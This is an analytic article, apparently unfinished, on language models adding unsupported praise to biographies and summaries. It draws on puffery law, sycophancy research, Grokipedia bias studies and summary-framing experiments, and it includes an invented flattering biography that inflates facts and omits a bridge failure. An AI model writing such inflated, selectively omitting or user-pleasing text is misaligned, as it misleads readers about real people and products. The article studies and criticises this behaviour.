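# Flattery of absent third parties in model-generated biographies and summaries

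## What counts as flattering someone who is not in the conversation

Third-party flattery is praise of someone other than the user or the model that goes beyond what the model's sources support. Large language models sometimes add it to the biographies, obituaries, speaker introductions, and career summaries they write. The person praised may be dead, or a stranger who will never read the text.

The following example is invented. A user gives a model some notes on Marta Ilves, a civil engineer, and asks for a short biography. According to the notes, Ilves was born in 1951, worked for a county roads department from 1975 to 2011, designed 14 small bridges, won a county prize in 1989 and died in 2020. One of her bridges closed in 1998 because of a design fault. The model writes:

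> Marta Ilves was born in 1951. She worked for the county roads department from 1975 to 2011 and brought tireless dedication to the job. A visionary in her field, she designed 40 small bridges. She won a county prize in 1989. The award-winning designer died in 2020. She leaves a lasting legacy.

The biography makes five checkable statements, about the year of birth, the years at the roads department, the number of bridges, the prize and the year of death. All match the notes except the number of bridges, which is a factual error, meaning a checkable statement that the source or the record contradicts.

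It also makes four evaluative claims, which are statements that judge a person or their work good or bad rather than report a checkable fact. Ilves's 1989 prize justifies "award-winning". The other three, "visionary", "tireless dedication" and "lasting legacy", are unsupported praise, meaning positive evaluative claims that the source neither makes nor attributes to anyone and that the stated facts do not justify. If the notes had quoted a colleague who called her a visionary, the model could have reported that as the colleague's opinion without adding anything of its own.

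Whether the facts justify a compliment is partly a matter of judgement. Ilves's thirty-six years in one job are rather weak evidence that she was tireless. "Lasting legacy" is harder to judge, since one could argue that any bridge is a legacy, but the notes don't show how many of the 14 bridges still stand.

The biography also leaves out the bridge's closure. This is an adverse fact, meaning a sourced fact that reflects badly on the subject and that a flattering text may omit. The omission makes no sentence in the biography false, but it gives readers the wrong idea of Ilves's career.

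An evaluator has reason to score praise, error and omission separately, because fixing one of these failures does not fix the others. Correcting 40 to 14 leaves the unsupported praise in place, and if the praise is removed too, the reader still does not learn about the fault. An error can also make the subject look worse, and a biography crediting Ilves with four bridges would be just as wrong as one claiming 40.

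### Puffery

Lawyers call praise that nobody can check "puffery." The term covers sellers' vague or exaggerated praise of their goods, which courts mostly decline to punish. In *Gordon v. Parmelee*, an 1861 Massachusetts case, a seller had allegedly lied about how productive the land was and how well it could support cattle. Chief Justice Bigelow ruled that such talk gave the buyer no defence against paying, even if the seller knew it was false. He cited a civil law maxim that simple commendation does not bind.

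In the Second Circuit's *Vulcan Metals Co., Inc. v. Simmons Mfg. Co.* (1918), Judge Learned Hand explained why the law excuses a seller's puffery. Vulcan had agreed to pay $75,000 for a vacuum-cleaner business, including its machines and patents, after hearing the seller praise the machines. There was evidence that they were nearly worthless. Hand wrote that there are "some kinds of talk which no sensible man takes seriously". Neither party usually believes what a seller says about his own wares, and each knows that the other does not. The law therefore assumes that buyers do not rely on puffery, and a buyer who did not rely on a statement cannot complain that it deceived him. Hand added that sellers use puffery mainly because its absence would make buyers suspicious.

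Hand excused the sales talk on the condition that buyer and seller stood on an equal footing, as they did here because Vulcan had had every chance to test the machine. He would have treated a chemist's opinion to a layman differently, because the layman may reasonably rely on it. He also did not excuse the seller's assurance that the cleaners had never been on the market. That was a statement of fact, and Hand thought a jury could find that it had mattered to the buyer. In the Ilves biography, "visionary" is like the sales talk, while "40 small bridges" is a statement of fact like the assurance about the market.

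People probably don't ignore puffery. The legal scholar Tushnet (2019), in *On Puffery*, argues that courts assume they do without evidence, and that sellers would hardly bother with puffery if it did nothing. One of her cases is C&H Sugar. In 1977 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered the company not to call its sugar superior without substantiation. In 1995 C&H got the order relaxed by arguing that its rivals' freedom to puff was hurting it, which makes sense only if puffery influences customers. Vague words can also convey specific claims. The FTC's research on "green" and "eco-friendly" found that 61% of consumers took such claims to mean that a product contained recycled materials, and 27% took them to mean that it did no environmental harm. A reader could similarly take "visionary" to mean that Ilves introduced new methods of building bridges.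 Tushnet would keep a puffery rule, but base it on the difficulty courts have in judging whether such claims are true.

The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) draws much the same distinctions as the Ilves example. It defines a misrepresentation as a statement contrary to fact, and a misleading omission as a failure to include information the audience needs to avoid being misled. It adds that not every omission is misleading. A one-line photo caption could fairly leave out the fault of 1998, but there is less excuse for leaving it out of a six-sentence biography that mentions a county prize. The FTC generally does not pursue obvious puffing, or honest opinions whose source and limits the audience understands.

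The excuse for puffery does not seem to cover a machine-written biography. The reader is not haggling with a seller and cannot test the bridges. The reader also sees no self-interest behind the text to discount, and so is closer to Hand's layman than to his businessman. Nor is there a source to weigh for the opinion that Ilves was a visionary, because nobody in the notes holds it.

### Why this is not simply sycophancy

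In ordinary usage, flattery is addressed to the person being flattered. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, collected dictionary definitions of sycophancy, several of which describe insincere praise of powerful people by someone who wants something from them. The philosophers Eylon and Heyd (2008) argue in *Flattery* that a flatterer praises someone excessively to win that person's favour, and so "it takes two for flattery". By that standard, nobody can now flatter Marta Ilves. Wittig, in *Some Notes on Flattery*, argues that we cannot pay the dead a compliment, since a compliment aims to please its hearer, but we can still speak about them in a complimentary way. "Third-party flattery" is therefore a slightly inaccurate term, which describes the text without implying a motive.

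Part of Eylon and Heyd's analysis applies even when the person being flattered doesn't hear the compliment. They argue that a flatterer's compliment conveys no knowledge even when it is true, because the flatterer might have said it even if it were false. Likewise, if a model would call any retired engineer a visionary, its use of the word in Ilves's biography is no evidence that she was one, though she may have been.

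In AI research, "sycophancy" means a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes it as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates two behaviours that both favour the user. In sycophantic agreement the model echoes a user's false claim, and in sycophantic praise it flatters the user directly.

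Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, come closest to the idea of unsupported praise, though they too study only praise of users. They count praise as excessive when it goes beyond what the situation warrants:

excess = max(0, observed praise − warranted praise)

How much praise a user warrants depends on the quality of what they did and the ability expected of them. "Great work" suits a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum but is too much for an engineer who has solved a similar one. For an absent person, the baseline has to come from the sources, and Ilves's notes warrant a little praise.

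People do not fully agree on where that baseline lies. When Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two veteran schoolteachers to mark excessive praise, the teachers' agreement with each other reached 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with the researchers averaged 0.45. People will probably also disagree about phrases like "lasting legacy". Using an LLM judge, a language model that grades or labels another model's text, does not remove the problem. GPT-5.4 ranked an excessive response above an acceptable one about 70% of the time, against 92% for the researchers' own measure. The comparison somewhat favours their measure, since they had tuned it on other judgements by the same annotators, but it suggests that a judge needs a stated baseline.

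Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a rule that puts the Ilves biography outside sycophancy altogether. A response is sycophantic, they argue, only if three conditions hold:

1. The user gives a cue, by expressing a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves.
2. The response shifts towards that cue.
3. The shift damages the response's epistemic integrity, for instance its grounding in fact or its willingness to correct the user.

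A user who pastes in notes and asks for a biography has given no opinion of Ilves. This does not meet the first condition, so the praise is not sycophancy, even if it is baseless. If the user had added "she was my mother and my hero", the same praise could be sycophancy.

Li and colleagues also accept implicit cues, which makes third-party flattery hard to separate from sycophancy. If the word "tribute" in a request counts as a cue, one might also argue that most people who ask for a biography hope for a kind one. A good deal of third-party flattery would then count as sycophancy toward the person asking.

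Users are known to influence how much AI assistants praise a piece of work. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants for feedback on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, first neutrally and then with a hint of the user's attitude, such as "I really like the poem" or "I did not write the poem". The assistants were more positive about texts that users said they liked or had written, and more negative about texts that users said they disliked. The experiment compared the tone of each answer with a neutral baseline, so it does not show whether any of the praise was undeserved. It also does not explain praise that appears when the user has given no hint.

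This is why the cause of third-party flattery is in dispute. When a model overpraises a user's own poem, the obvious explanation is that the praise pleases the user. Ilves is not in the conversation, so pleasing her cannot directly explain the praise, which must have another cause.

### How training produces a model's way of writing

The possible causes lie in different parts of a model's training. The first part is pretraining, which produces a base model, trained only to predict text and not yet made into an assistant. The developers gather an enormous body of text. At each point in a passage, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A training algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this an immense number of times. Nothing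 in this process indicates which sentences are fair or well founded. If "tireless" usually precedes "dedication" in the training text, the model will tend to put "dedication" after "tireless".

Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes AI assistants as "grown" rather than programmed like ordinary software. During pretraining on existing text, a model develops a genre prior, an expectation of how a given kind of document describes people. For example, a base model would continue an obituary and a police report about the same man differently.

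A base model continues documents rather than answering requests, so developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then use preference training to make it produce answers that people, or models imitating people, prefer. Sharma and colleagues describe the usual method. Workers see several answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers by predicted human preference. Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, then makes the assistant more likely to give answers with high scores. Models can also make some of the choices. Anthropic has Claude rank possible responses and can use those rankings to train later versions.

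A small bias in the choices can affect many biographies through this process. Suppose workers comparing two biographies chose the warmer one 55 times in 100. The reward model would then score warmth slightly higher, and reinforcement learning would apply that advantage to every biography the assistant wrote during training, including those of people the workers had never heard of.

Pretraining may shape an assistant's manners as well as its knowledge. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some experimental support. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, and pushing the activity along it strengthens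 or weakens the trait. Vectors taken from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant, which suggests that later training mostly strengthens or weakens existing traits. This result concerns broad traits rather than specific habits, such as calling someone "visionary" in a biography, but it is a reason not to assume that any habit of an assistant began with preference training.

Four explanations of third-party flattery are in play, and more than one of them could be true:

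- Obituaries, press releases and official biographies praise their subjects, and a model that has learned from them writes the same way.
- The people and models that compare answers prefer warm portraits to plain ones, so preference training pushes assistants towards praise.
- Training has made assistants cautious about real people, and a kind word about a named person is safer than a critical one.
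- The model treats a request for a biography as a sign that the user wants a favourable one, and writes accordingly.

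## How much models praise the people they write about

All four explanations assume that models overpraise people, but the evidence for this is indirect. Researchers have measured laudatory sentences, favourable slant, positive words and changes of tone, and any of these can occur without unsupported praise. In Marta Ilves's biography, the justified "award-winning" would raise a count of positive words, and the omission of the bridge closure would register as slant in her favour.

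### What Wikipedia's editors have noticed

*Signs of AI writing* is the fullest catalogue of examples. It is a guide by Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who look for undisclosed machine-written text in the encyclopedia. One entry covers undue emphasis on significance and legacy, and lists warning phrases such as "indelible mark" and "key turning point". The editors complain that chatbots puff up a subject by tying arbitrary details of it to something larger. A 2024 edit called the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". Another edit presented the Spanish spelling of a Philippine town's name as a sign of an "enduring legacy" of resistance. A 2025 draft described an early aircraft engine as little used, but also as a contribution to the history of aviation.

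None of these examples is about a person, so the habit is broader than third-party flattery. The editors give their own illustration for people, in which the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". The second phrase is unsupported praise, and it replaces the fact that might have justified a compliment.

The most common signs have changed over time. In the October 2026 version, the five signs that the editors list as most frequent in new machine-written text include canned emphasis on sources and media coverage, but not inflated significance. This emphasis makes sense on Wikipedia, where a subject generally needs coverage in independent sources to qualify for an article. A newer draft might mention that several newspapers had profiled Ilves, where an older one would have called her a visionary. The claim about newspapers can be checked, so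 it is not unsupported praise. An evaluator who searched only for words like "visionary" would record an improvement, even though readers would still come away thinking that Ilves was important.

The guide collects examples but doesn't count how many machine-written biographies lack these signs. It also has a selection problem. Some people come to Wikipedia to promote themselves, an employer or a client, and they may have asked a chatbot for a flattering text or given it a press release to work from. Editors usually don't see the prompt. They also collect only text they recognise as machine-written, and the guide warns that people are bad at this, citing a 2025 study in which participants did no better than chance. Plain, accurate machine-written biographies probably attract less notice than gushing ones, which would make the gushing ones look more typical than they are.

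### Grokipedia

Grokipedia avoids part of this problem because its articles do not come from people seeking publicity. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched it in October 2025 as an encyclopedia written by its model Grok. Nearly every article has a Wikipedia counterpart under the same title, so researchers can compare it with a version written by humans.

*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) compared the opening sections of 374 pairs of articles: 170 on US politics, 145 on geopolitics and 59 on conspiracy-related subjects. The study used Gemma 3, a small Google model, to classify each sentence by whether it praised, admired or glorified something or someone. An article's score was the share of sentences in its opening that did.

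Articles with high scores in one encyclopedia tended to have high scores in the other. The rank correlation was 0.47 for US politics, 0.65 for geopolitics and 0.54 for conspiracy-related subjects, where 1 means both encyclopedias rank the articles in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Some of this agreement may come from copying, because Grokipedia reproduces some Wikipedia articles word for word, more often the popular ones, and the sample came from Wikipedia's 5,000 most-viewed pages. The correlation also doesn't show whether Grokipedia praises more overall, since the order would stay the same if Grok added an equal amount of praise to every article.

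Hadad and colleagues point to excess praise in particular Grokipedia articles. The openings of its articles on Donald Trump, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth and Steve Bannon were more laudatory than Wikipedia's and focused less on controversy. Its openings on Rudy Giuliani, Laura Loomer and Alex Jones were also more laudatory. All eight are figures of the American right, so this looks more like political favour than general kindness towards people.

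Most of the underlying story survived the rewriting. Hadad and colleagues extracted from the full articles who supported or opposed whom, and gave each prominent person, organisation or country a balance between −1 and 1:

balance = (support − conflict) / (support + conflict)

One balance measures how an actor treats others, and another measures how others treat the actor. For more than three-quarters of the actors, each balance was about the same in both encyclopedias. Where Grok added praise, it may have done so mainly through wording and emphasis, without inventing friends and enemies for its subjects.

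The labels don't show whether the praise was deserved, because the researchers told Gemma not to evaluate factual accuracy. It could label a sentence about a medal laudatory as readily as one calling the recipient a hero. The sample also includes articles that are not about people, such as the one on Project 2025, a conservative policy programme.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' full articles, collected in March 2026, on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. Four LLM judges rated each article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" its subject to "strongly biased in favor". Across all four judges, 39% of the ratings of Grokipedia articles were not neutral, compared with 29.7% for Wikipedia. The biased ratings were more often favourable than unfavourable for both encyclopedias,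 and the imbalance was greater for Grokipedia.

These percentages are shares of ratings, and the judges differed enormously in how readily they called an article neutral:

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |

Across both encyclopedias, DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. Every judge found Grokipedia less neutral, including the model that wrote it, so the ranking of the encyclopedias is fairly reliable. The estimated amount of bias is not reliable, because an evaluator who used only DeepSeek would conclude that slanted articles on politicians are uncommon, while one who used only Claude would find them to be the norm.

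The finding that the bias is mostly favourable also relies on Claude's ratings. Claude rated 55.1% of articles as biased in the subject's favour and 19.8% as biased against, while the other three models split their biased ratings more evenly between the two directions. On a scale from −2 to 2, Mistral's expected rating for a politician of average ideology was close to neutral, at −0.07 in Wikipedia and 0.08 in Grokipedia. Claude's were 0.27 and 0.55. Vlahos and colleagues did not have people rate the articles, so the study can't show whether Claude finds bias too often or DeepSeek too rarely. The wording of the prompt seems to matter less than the choice of judge. When the researchers removed their definition of neutrality from the prompt and repeated part of the test, 86% of the ratings stayed the same.

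The ideology of a politician's party explained 22% of the variation in the ratings of Grokipedia's articles, compared with 6% for Wikipedia's, and Grokipedia's articles were most favourable to the economic right. For a politician of average ideology, Grokipedia's article was still 0.165 points more favourable than Wikipedia's. This difference may reflect a milder tendency to favour politicians in general, or xAI's instructions to Grok.

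This kind of rating measures unsupported praise only indirectly. A judge could call an article favourable because it praises the minister, plays down a scandal, or takes the minister's side in a dispute. Only the first involves added praise, and the rating does not distinguish it from the other two.

### People who do not exist

A model that writes about a fictional person has no record to follow, so it has to supply the tone itself. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, examined about a million invented Americans, of the kind researchers use to simulate opinion polls. Each persona began with census data that gave little more than age, sex, race and state. Six open models then added progressively more detail. In one version, a model chose measurable attributes, such as income and occupation, from fixed lists. In another, it also made up subjective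 ones, such as political affiliation and hobbies. In the freest version, it wrote a description in its own words.

The more the model wrote, the more positive the text became, and the free descriptions were the most positive. They often contained words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship, even though the prompts specified realistic, diverse and unbiased personas.

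The "tireless dedication" in Ilves's biography filled a similar gap. But positive sentiment is only a rough measure of praise. The researchers measured it with TextBlob, a program that scores text largely by its vocabulary, and a sentence like "She is proud of her heritage" contains a positive word but no praise. A row of census data also has hardly any tone. Because the people are fictional, there are no facts to show that a description is too kind. A comparison with real people's accounts of their lives would help, because those accounts might mention love and family just as often.

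### Summaries

A model writes a summary from a source text, so any praise it adds should be easier to detect. The results for summaries are more mixed.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, studied 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles by 27 systems. They counted a summary as framed if it pushed readers towards one interpretation of the event, for instance through selective emphasis, evaluative wording or blame. Three OpenAI models voted on each summary, and experts checked 320 of them. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had judged unframed. To correct for these errors, Pastorino and Moosavi counted each summary as 0.778 of a framed one if the models had voted it framed and 0.163 if they had not, then took the average. A system's estimated rate must therefore lie between 16.3% and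 77.8%, which makes the systems look more alike than they did in the raw votes.

Unlike most of this research, the study includes a baseline of summaries written by people. By the same measure, about 53% of the human summaries were framed in political news and 31% in health and science. Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often exceeded these rates, and in politics nearly all of them did. Smaller models often fell below them, though perhaps only because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation.

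Framing can also be negative, however. One of the articles reported a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. The human summary stated this plainly, while a system's summary added a negative judgement by calling it "a growing scandal". The experiment is evidence that models insert evaluations where a human writer did not, but it does not show how many of those evaluations are positive.

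Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, did record the direction. They had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from CNN and NPR. GPT-4o-mini then labelled every original and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the label changed in 21.86% of cases. Adding up the different kinds of change gives the share of summaries that came out more positive or more negative than the original:

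| Model | Reviews: more positive | Reviews: more negative | Interviews: more positive | Interviews: more negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

Among the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, in 6% to 7% of cases for three of the models and 21% for Phi-3-mini. Among the interviews, it was from negative to neutral, in 9% to 13% of cases. Only 2% to 3% of all the summaries turned a neutral text positive, fewer than one would expect if the models had a strong tendency to praise.

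The table could still hide some favouritism. Amazon reviews are mostly positive. If this sample was too, the positive reviews that became neutral could outnumber the negative ones that improved, even if a much larger share of the negative ones changed. Settling this would require knowing what share of each group changed.

In the December 2025 version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues report an experiment that was not in the July version. Seventy people read either original product reviews or chatbot summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the originals. UC San Diego's publicity article, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, reports that customers are 32% more likely to buy after reading a summary, and attributes this to the summaries'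 positive framing. The difference is actually 32 percentage points, which makes them about 60% more likely to buy.

The two accounts are compatible because of how the researchers chose the summaries. Alessa and colleagues told their peer reviewers that participants saw only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive. In the July data, that happened to about 4% of the reviews. The experiment therefore shows how strongly people respond when a model makes this change, not how often models make it.

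The December version also gives a higher overall rate of changed tone, 26.42%, because the researchers added two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, at a reviewer's request. These changed the tone of 46% and 42% of the interviews, far more than any of the original four, so newer models are not necessarily more faithful to a source's tone. Another reviewer objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison, and the researchers accepted that they could not tell whether people would have done better.

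None of the summaries in this study were of a person's life, although those of interviews come closer than those about headphones. In Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, Alessa named summaries of students' profiles in school admissions as a case where a change of framing could affect how a person comes across.

TripAdvisor's AI-generated hotel summaries seem to be more positive than guest reviews. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared the summaries for 905 US hotels with 96,630 reviews. They used VADER, a program that scores text by its positive and negative words on a scale from −1 to 1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was widest for poorly rated hotels, at around 0.4, and for hotels with few reviews.

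Some of that gap may come from comparing an average of review scores with the score of a single summary. Suppose nine guests write reviews scoring 0.9 and a tenth writes one scoring −0.9. The average is 0.72, but a fair summary, with several compliments and one complaint, could easily score 0.9. This explanation is less convincing for bad hotels, where complaints should take up much more of a fair summary. TripAdvisor may also have asked for tactful summaries, which would explain some of the positivity.

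### How general the pattern is

Models seem to write most favourably when they have to supply much of the content themselves. The descriptions of invented Americans had almost no source material and were cheerful, while the product review summaries had a complete source and were, if anything, slightly muted. Hotel summaries were also most inflated when there were the fewest reviews to draw on. If thin sources lead to more praise, a model would be more likely to flatter an obscure engineer with half a page of notes than a president. The Grokipedia studies cannot test this, because they cover politicians and frequently viewed pages.

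The tendency varies even within one kind of document. How favourably Grokipedia describes politicians depends on their views, and a model summarising the news can make a story harsher than a journalist would. The percentages also do not carry over to the models of late 2026. The summary experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the newest Grokipedia articles in these studies date from March 2026. Wikipedia's list of signs is more recent and suggests that the wording of praise changes from one generation of models to the next. It is reasonable to believe that models often describe people more kindly than their sources do, but none of these studies measures how much unsupported praise a typical biography contains.

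## The view that praise is copied from the genres of biography

Short texts about a named person usually come from someone with a reason to be kind. People write their own website biographies, employers write staff pages and press releases, publicists write speaker introductions, and families write death notices. Encyclopedia editors and critical journalists write about people too, but mostly about those who are already well known. A model that has learned to predict all this text will praise people because the text does. On this view, third-party flattery is accurate imitation that nobody needs to have intended.

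The view also explains why the praise lacks support. A daughter who calls her late mother tireless has watched her work for decades, and death notices often use the word without giving evidence because the writer doesn't need to. A model can learn when to use the word without learning what justified it. When it then calls Marta Ilves tireless, the praise is unsupported, because the model has only half a page of notes and no memories of her.

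### Praise as an average over genres

A prompt rarely settles what kind of document should follow it. "Write a short biography of Marta Ilves" could lead to an encyclopedia entry, a company profile or a tribute. The genre view treats the chance that a sentence contains praise as a weighted average over these possibilities:

P(praise | prompt) = Σ P(genre | prompt) × P(praise | genre)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 5% of sentences in encyclopedia entries praise the subject, compared with 40% in profiles and 60% in tributes. Suppose also that the prompt gives these genres probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then:

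0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.265

A six-sentence biography would contain between one and two sentences of praise on average. The encyclopedia is the most likely genre, but it accounts for less than a tenth of the praise. If the prompt made an encyclopedia much more likely, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 for the three genres, the expected share of sentences that are praise would fall to about 0.09. Half of that praise would still come from profiles and tributes, although their combined probability is only 0.1.

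Individual drafts vary a good deal around the average. What a model has already written becomes part of the context for the rest, so a biography that opens with a compliment looks less like an encyclopedia entry. By Bayes' rule, one sentence of praise lowers the probability of an encyclopedia entry in the first example from 0.5 to 0.09, and raises those of a profile and a tribute to 0.45 each. The chance that the next sentence praises Ilves is then 0.46. In the second example, one compliment raises the chance of another from 0.09 to 0.27. If the genre view is right, a model asked for the same biography many times should therefore produce some drafts with almost no praise and others full of it, rather than a little in each.

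### What obituaries praise

The praise rates in this calculation are guesses, but there is plenty of evidence that writers in some genres tend to praise their subjects. Markowitz, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2025), in *An exploration of basic human values in 38 million obituaries*, analysed American obituaries from the past 30 years. They describe obituaries as curated highlights of a life, shared by people close to the deceased. One example credits a man with "extraordinary energy, enthusiasm and generosity". The obituaries averaged 175 words, about the length of the short biographies people request from chatbots. They came from Legacy.com, a memorial website that hosts about 70% of US death notices, according to PsyPost's *Scientists analyzed 38 million obituaries and found a hidden story*.

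A program searched each obituary for words associated with ten values. It found words for tradition, which includes religion, in 80% of the obituaries and words for benevolence in 76%. These percentages don't measure how often obituaries praise people. The benevolence words include "wife" and "mother", for example, so the program would count a bare list of surviving relatives. Achievement words appeared in fewer than a quarter of the obituaries. A model that had learned to praise people mainly from American obituaries would therefore be more likely to call Ilves loving and faithful than visionary, a word that seems better suited to a company profile.

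Employers also praise the dead in obituaries. In *Obituaries of Female and Male Leaders From 1974 to 2016*, Zehnter, Olsen and Kirchler (2018) studied 1,415 newspaper obituaries from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, all written by the organisations where the leaders had worked. They call obituaries "positively biased". They sorted the descriptions into agency (for example "independent"), competence, communion (for example "caring") and likability, with no category for failings. Between 1974 and 2016, competence words fell from 23% to 13% of the descriptions of men, while communion words rose from about 28% to 39%.

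Obituaries also praise men and women for different things. Markowitz and colleagues found that men's obituaries had more to do with achievement and power, and women's with benevolence. If models copy obituaries, they should copy this difference, so changing Marta Ilves to Martin in otherwise identical notes should produce more compliments about achievement and fewer about kindness.

Ordinary language also leans towards the positive, though this explains less. In 1969 Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna Hypothesis, that people everywhere use positive words more often than negative ones. Dodds, Clark and colleagues tested it in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014), using 24 collections of text in ten languages, including books, tweets, song lyrics and film subtitles. They paid native speakers to rate about 10,000 common words in each language from 1 (saddest) to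 9 (happiest), with 5 as neutral. The median word scored above 5 in every collection, and rare words were about as positive as common ones.

Dodds and colleagues warn that this does not make every text positive. By their measure, *Moby Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* both end unhappily. A mild preference for happy words might make a biography slightly warmer, but it seems too weak to explain calling a county engineer a visionary. There is some evidence that models pick up this preference. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found that a base model rated gains of money as more intensely good than it rated equal losses as bad, and they suggest that the model may have inherited this from human language.

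### What is in the training text

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) searched 24 snapshots of the archive for English-language websites with an "about" page and found 10.3 million. About 7.7 million belonged to organisations and 2.6 million to individuals. The "about" pages contained 3.1 billion words, or roughly 300 each. Nearly all of them presumably describe their subject as the subject would like to appear.

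That is a large amount of self-description, but it is a small part of the web. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, trained a classifier to sort a cleaned sample of Common Crawl, 200 billion tokens long, into 24 formats. They also looked at what happens when developers keep only the pages that an automatic quality filter scores highly. One of the two filters, FineWeb-Edu, looks for educational value. The other, DCLM-fasttext, looks for pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table gives the share of tokens in the formats that bear most on biography:

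| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal "about" pages | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Organisations' news, including press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Neutral reference articles, as on Wikipedia | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Professional non-fiction, including profiles and obituaries | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |

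Before filtering, the three self-promoting formats together have a larger share than neutral reference articles (6.2% against 3.6%). After filtering, reference articles have the larger share, by more than three to one with FineWeb-Edu and five to one with DCLM-fasttext. This is evidence against the genre view, at least for models whose developers filter this way. But both filters also increase the share of professional non-fiction, which includes both flattering and critical profiles, so the change is less clear than it looks. Most pages in all five formats are not about a person.

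Other filters remove less self-promotion. Lucy and colleagues tested a set of simple rules, used by several developers, that filter pages by features such as length and repeated text. The rules removed only about 17% of the sampled pages from executive coaches' websites, compared with 42% for jewellery designers, whose pages tend to have more pictures and less prose.

An experiment could settle how much the mix of genres in the training text matters. Wettig and colleagues trained small models on differently filtered text, but they tested them on general knowledge and common sense. The genre view predicts that if such models were asked to continue a biography, those trained on more press releases would praise more. Wettig and colleagues have published their labelled text, so the experiment would not be especially hard.

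The overall mix of documents also matters less than the documents that resemble the one in the prompt. The web contains critical journalism and a Wikipedia article about almost any president. For somebody like Ilves, it might contain a staff page, a local press release and a death notice. If the genre view is right, obscure people should therefore receive more unearned praise than famous ones. This fits the earlier, indirect evidence that models write most favourably when they have little source material.

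### Common praise in place of rare facts

Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup offers a related explanation. Its editors argue that a model tends towards the most statistically likely wording, which is whatever applies to the widest variety of cases. Online text generally describes famous people in positive, important-sounding language, while specific facts about any one of them are rare. The model therefore replaces rare facts with common praise, and the subject becomes "simultaneously less specific and more exaggerated". In an example from their guide, the inventor of a train-coupling device becomes a titan of industry.

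The genre mixture alone does not explain why model-written tributes lose detail. Human obituaries are full of names, dates and places, so a perfect imitation would be specific as well as kind. The loss suggests imperfect imitation, which could happen if the model chooses the most likely option too consistently. If 60% of sentences in tributes contain praise, a faithful imitator would praise in 60% of its sentences, but a model that always chose the more likely option would praise in every one. The same model would never praise in encyclopedia entries, since only 5% of their sentences contain praise in this example. Overusing the most likely wording should therefore exaggerate the differences between genres.

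The argument works best when a model is writing from memory. If the model has learned few details about an inventor, "revolutionary" is a safer continuation than a particular device, because the word could follow almost any inventor's name. The argument works less well when the user has supplied notes. "Designed 14 small bridges" is rare on the web, but very likely in a biography based on notes that contain it. The editors' theory doesn't explain why a model would keep that fact and add "visionary" next to it, as in the Ilves example. To do that, the model must have learned that biographies contain compliments as well as facts.

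Besides genre, the editors cite later training on human feedback, which they say adjusts a model towards the most broadly palatable prose. That training could favour the same compliments. They also point out that many features of machine writing appear in editorials, blogs and fan fiction, so some of these habits began with people.

### Writing in the voice of supporters

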